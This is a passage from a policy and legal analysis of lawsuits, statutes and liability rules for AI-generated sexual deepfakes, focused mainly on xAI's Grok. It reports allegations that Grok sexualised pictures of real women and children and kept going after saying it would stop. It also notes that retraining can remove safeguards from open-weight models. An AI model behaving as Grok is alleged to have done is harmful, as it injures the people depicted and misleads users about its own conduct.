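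Nobody outside the platforms can yet tell how common wrongful removals are. Techdirt calls on companies to cover the Act in their transparency reports. Figures on requests, removals, refusals, restored pictures and the time each decision took would help. These figures would also show whether a platform was ignoring victims, which the FTC would otherwise learn only from complaints.

### Private messages and the work left to victims

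Much synthetic NCII circulates in private groups and disappearing messages that the victim cannot open. The Take It Down Act excludes email but not messaging services, so she can in principle request removal from a group chat, but someone in the group has to tell her about the picture and help her locate it. On a service with end-to-end encryption, the company can't inspect the message unless a participant reports it.

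A law could require such services to check pictures on users' phones before encrypting them. That would extend hash matching to private conversations, but it would also put a scanning system on the devices of millions of people who have done nothing wrong, and governments might later want the system to look for other material. A simpler step is to make it easy for any recipient to send a report to the company, though this relies on someone in the group being willing to object.

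Li told Hindi that the Act may correct the platform failure that the X test exposed, but still leaves survivors to search for their own abuse, document it, report it and start again when it reappears. The right form can also be hard to find. According to Indicator, a review by Rachel Keels, a master's student at Cornell Tech, found that advertisements for paid removal services can push platforms' free forms down the search results.

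Several measures could reduce this work. The FTC wants platforms to give each request a tracking number and tell the victim what they decided. A single StopNCII entry can reach many companies. Shultz and colleagues want regulators to investigate on their own initiative, without waiting for a victim's complaint. The Take It Down Act already lets an authorised representative make requests, so a helpline could do the searching and paperwork for someone who cannot bear to look at the pictures again. Congress provided no money for this in the Act.

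## Lawsuits and product liability: who pays when prevention fails

Regulators' fines go to governments, so a person who wants compensation for a synthetic picture usually has to sue. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer, told Fortune (2026) in January that X users were turning photos from her profile into sexual images. On 15 January she sued xAI in a New York state court through her lawyers, C.A. Goldberg, and the case moved to federal court almost immediately.

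St. Clair alleges that Grok sexualised pictures of her as an adult and as a child, and continued after replying that it would stop. Her lawyers argue that Grok is unreasonably dangerous as designed, which would make xAI liable without proof that it was careless (strict liability). They also argue that Grok is a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers harm to a whole community, such as pollution.

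xAI responded by suing her in Texas, where it says its terms of service required her to bring any case. She calls that suit "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp*. The New York judge refused her emergency relief in January, as Mealey's' *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026) reported. In July he refused to delay the case's transfer to Texas while she asked an appeals court to stop it, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). Neither ruling decided whether xAI is liable.

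Other people and two US states have since sued.

| Who sued | Main claims | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Four people, for a proposed class | Grok made sexual images of them without consent | Judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas |
| Three Tennessee teenagers, for a proposed class (March 2026) | CSAM, defective design, negligence, public nuisance | Two more plaintiffs joined in July, and the suit now also targets Stability AI |
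| Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of MuslimGirl.com (18 November) | California's law on sexual images, defective design, failure to warn, negligence | Just begun |
| Virginia and Oregon (23 November) | Misleading consumers about Grok's safety | Just begun |

X's terms have directed users' lawsuits to northern Texas since November 2024. In the first case in the table, xAI argued that three of the four plaintiffs had accepted those terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). The fourth, who apparently does not use X, alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child. The judge kept the case in California, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. Terms of service are generally a weak defence against victims' claims, because many victims may never have dealt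 with the company.

Virginia and Oregon have sued SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February, alleging that the company misled people about Grok's safety while promoting a "spicy" mode without proper guardrails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). A claim about a company's own promises is easier to bring than one about a picture, because the court does not have to decide who created the picture.

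### Did the user or xAI make the picture?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents US courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. It is stronger than the EU's hosting exemption because a service generally keeps its protection even after learning that the material is illegal. If a man makes a fake nude of a coworker with another company's tool and posts it on X, her lawsuit against X over the post will usually fail. If he makes it with Grok, a court must decide whether he, xAI or both supplied the picture.

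Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that users asked Grok to sexualise a photograph she had posted, and that Grok published pictures of her in lingerie and without her hijab. Her lawyers argue that a prompt "is a request for material; it is not the material itself", according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). St. Clair's lawyers also describe Grok's output as xAI's own creation.

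xAI can reply that the user chose the victim and asked for the very feature that makes the picture unlawful. The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", according to the libertarian magazine Reason. That would probably not save xAI, because Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information.

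Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects platforms that use generative AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's review, describes two cases in which a California federal court found that Meta might lose its protection by using generative AI to enhance or revise advertisements. The same court protected X, which had used AI only to moderate posts. Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, expects Section 230 to be a weaker defence for AI output than for social media posts. That seems right for pictures that Grok generates and publishes itself. X Corp.'s argument that a separate company, xAI, supplied the pictures is slightly better, but Al-Khatahtbeh answers that X built Grok into its platform as a feature.

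A model host is in a different position because its users supply the files. The closest precedent is the US government's case against EZ Lynk, which offered software that alters vehicles through what Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, calls a type of app store. A federal appeals court let the case proceed in 2025 because the government alleged that EZ Lynk had helped develop the unlawful software. By analogy, a host would probably keep its Section 230 protection if it only stored an adapter, but might lose it if it helped the adapter's author build it.

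xAI's own account of Grok is double-edged. Minnesota banned nudification tools from 1 August 2026, and xAI sued to block the law as a restriction on speech. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) points out that xAI calls its image generator a "tool" and its output "images and videos that users create". Crediting users with the pictures helps xAI under Section 230, but calling Grok a tool makes it easier to treat as a product.

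Minnesota's position could also hurt victims. The state argues that its law regulates a tool, not speech, because Grok only helps users generate content, and it cites a case in which Section 230 protected a website. Companies could use that argument against victims who claim that Grok created the pictures. A federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law in October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

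### Can an image generator be a defective product?

US product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have often refused to apply it to ideas or information. In 2025, however, a Florida federal court ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot app could be a product under that law. The trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, but it gives plaintiffs a way to challenge an app's design rather than the content of a particular message.

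Plaintiffs usually have to show that a safer design was feasible. Al-Khatahtbeh lists filtered training data, red teaming, and checks on requests and outputs. xAI's January restrictions are evidence that it could have refused these requests earlier. The Federal Rules of Evidence normally forbid using a later fix to prove a defect, but allow it as proof that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes this.

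The type of harm is another obstacle, because product claims traditionally compensate physical injury or damage to property. A fake nude more often causes distress and lost income. Megan Hurley, one of dozens of Minnesota women whose pictures the same man had altered, told legislators that she missed two months of work and went into debt. US states differ on when someone can recover for emotional harm alone, which helps explain why plaintiffs add other claims. The California law that Al-Khatahtbeh is suing under allows $1,500 to $50,000 per violation, or up to $250,000 for malice, so she does not have to prove the dollar value of her humiliation.

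### Does a user's crime break the chain?

A company can also argue that the user's deliberate crime, not its product, caused the harm. US courts often accept this argument, but not when the crime was the danger the company should have guarded against. For instance, a landlord who ignores a broken lock may be liable for a burglary.

This exception fits the claims against xAI well. Press reports had described Grok undressing women since May 2025, and SpaceX later told investors that third parties had already misused its AI. Miers told Reason that it would be hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. That limit is fair, but it protects xAI only if its safeguards were reasonable, which the plaintiffs dispute.

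The Tennessee teenagers' case involves more parties. Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of their law firms, alleges that xAI also profited by licensing its technology to third-party apps. If those apps sent their requests to xAI's servers, xAI could have refused the requests or cut off the apps. In the amended suit, the plaintiffs accuse Stability AI of training open-weight models on CSAM and releasing them without adequate safeguards. They say nudify apps were built on these models as a result. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the alleged perpetrators include one plaintiff's stepfather and another's male friend.

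Stability AI could not have cut off anyone running a downloaded copy. The training data is a more promising basis for a negligence claim, because hash matching can find known CSAM before training begins. The plaintiffs would still have to show that cleaner data would have prevented their injuries. Creţu and colleagues' experiments suggest this will be difficult, since filtered models could still combine separate concepts and relearn what their developers had removed.

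### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles for the EU one of these questions disputed in America. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs older products, although a substantial update can bring an older product under the new rules.

A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, given its foreseeable uses. A claimant would have a strong case that an image service is defective if it violates the AI Act's ban on undressing tools. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causal link in some technically complex cases. The company cannot reduce what it owes the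 victim by showing that a third party also contributed to the damage, so a user's crime is a weaker defence than in the US.

Victims can claim compensation under the directive for three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work; and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. These categories leave out much of the harm that synthetic media cause.

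| Example | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A woman develops diagnosed depression after a fake nude spreads | Yes, if she proves the defect and the causal link |
| The picture humiliates her but causes no recognised illness | No |
| A pensioner sends her savings to a fraudster with a cloned voice | No, because her loss is purely financial |
| A fake recording persuades someone not to vote | No |

A woman with diagnosed depression can also claim the income she lost because of it and, where national law allows, compensation for her suffering. The company may object that the directive does not treat information, such as the content of a media file, as a product. Her best answer is that the defect lies in the generator, which lacked safeguards, rather than in the picture it produced.

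The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives away an adapter would normally be exempt, but a company that releases open weights to attract paying customers probably would not. If an app builder puts a volunteer's free model into a commercial product, the app builder, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the model. This protects volunteers and still gives the app's victims someone to sue, as long as they can find the app builder.

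An online marketplace can be liable if it leads an average consumer to believe that it, or a trader under its control, supplies the product. The claimant must first ask the marketplace to identify a responsible company in the EU or the marketplace's own supplier, and the marketplace has a month to answer. This rule could matter for app stores that sell an offshore developer's image editor, depending on how the stores present it. It fits a model host less well when a hobbyist offers a model as a free download and no trader sells it.

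Another proposal would have helped people whose losses the directive excludes. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in ordinary negligence claims involving AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims for humiliation or stolen savings therefore still depend largely on national law.

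### Russmedia and the duty to check before publishing

Data protection law fills part of this gap because it allows compensation for distress. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice used it to impose much stricter duties on a website than the usual rules for hosts do. The case began in 2018, when an unknown person placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

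The court held that Russmedia shared responsibility with the advertiser for the personal data in the advertisement. Before publication, a site like Russmedia's must identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life or health. It must then check whether the advertiser is the person the data describes. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another legal exception applies. The site must also take measures against copying. The hosting exemption does not remove these duties, so it was not enough for Russmedia to take the advertisement down quickly.

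The judgment did not involve AI or a social network. The court relied on Russmedia's role in publishing the advertisements, including terms that let it copy and distribute them for its own commercial purposes. Many social networks have similar terms, so victims can argue that those networks have the same duty. But checking the identity of everyone who mentions another person's health, religion or politics would obstruct ordinary conversation and end much anonymous speech. In September 2026 the EU's data protection authorities adopted the final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), which covers personal data in advertisements in a section specifically about online marketplaces.

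The ruling most clearly helps a person shown in a fake nude in an advertisement on such a marketplace. It might also support a claim against a site where users post paid requests for sexual pictures of a named person. It does not directly support a claim against a company that only published a model's weights, because the duty concerns personal data in an advertisement.

### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

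The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. A company that is liable on this basis will compare the cost of a safeguard with the compensation it would otherwise owe, and choose whichever is cheaper.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer supplies a model to an app builder whose photo editor would cause $1 million of harm a year without safeguards.

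| Release | Safeguard | Yearly cost | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Developer filters requests and pictures on its servers | $100,000 | $800,000 |
| Closed | App builder adds its own filter | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Open-weight | Developer changes the model before release | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Open-weight | App builder filters on its own servers | $200,000 | $800,000 |

With the closed model, the developer should be liable. It would spend $100,000 on its filter and pay $200,000 for the remaining harm, a total of $300,000. If the app builder were liable instead, the total would be $400,000.

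With the open-weight model, the app builder can prevent harm for less money than the developer can. If the developer were liable, it would pay compensation for the full $1 million of harm, because spending $400,000 on prevention would reduce that compensation by only $300,000. The app builder would then have no reason to install a filter. Making the app builder liable reduces the total to $400,000.

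However, holding only one company liable can discourage a useful second safeguard. If the app builder's filter leaves $200,000 of harm, and the developer could halve that by spending $20,000 on better testing, the testing is worthwhile. But a developer with no liability has no financial reason to do it. The EU directive addresses this by letting a victim claim the full amount from any company liable for the same damage, leaving the companies to divide the cost. A negligence rule could also hold each company responsible for omitting any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent.

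The argument also holds only if the liable company can pay. An app builder with $50,000 in assets cannot lose more than that, so it will not spend $200,000 on a filter to avoid a $1 million judgment. Many nudify operators also hide their identities, and a victim may not know which user altered her picture. More than half of victims do not know the perpetrator, according to testimony cited by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office.

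Plaintiffs have good reason to sue large companies, which are more likely to be able to pay. SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from the Grok lawsuits and other claims. But a company that can pay may not be able to prevent the harm. App stores and payment companies could require providers of image-editing tools to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check the tools' filters. The EU directive also allows countries to use compensation schemes when no liable company can pay.

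Full liability for open-weight developers could cost more than it saves. Suppose the model in the example is worth $5 million a year to its users but earns its developer only $200,000. If the developer had to pay $1 million in compensation, it would withdraw the model, and society would lose $5 million in benefits to avoid $1 million in harm. This is a good reason to limit such a developer's liability to cases where it omitted cheap and effective safeguards, such as removing known CSAM, but not to exempt it from every claim.

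### Duties for people who modify models

Lawsuits come after the harm, and courts would often have to guess at the figures in such a calculation. Legislators could instead impose duties in advance on downstream developers, meaning people or companies that modify someone else's model. This group includes adapter developers and many app builders.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compare three approaches: regulating downstream developers directly, requiring the original developer to reduce the risks of modification, and relying on voluntary guidance or clearer liability law. They recommend guidance for everyone and some duties on original developers. They also want policymakers to monitor downstream developers and be prepared to introduce targeted duties, such as testing a modified model for new dangers or reporting incidents, if those developers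 can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

Williams and colleagues are cautious about regulating downstream developers directly because they are numerous and varied, and small firms would find compliance hardest. Downstream developers may also know too little about the original model to test it well. These concerns are reasonable for AI in general, but original developers can do less to prevent misuse of open-weight image models, because retraining can remove their safeguards. The company behind a commercial image editor can at least test its own product and filter its output.

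Under the Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. An app builder that retrains an open model to undress people in images could not shift liability to the original developer. Someone who makes a free adapter for the same purpose would probably be covered by the exception for non-commercial software, and victims would have to rely on national law.
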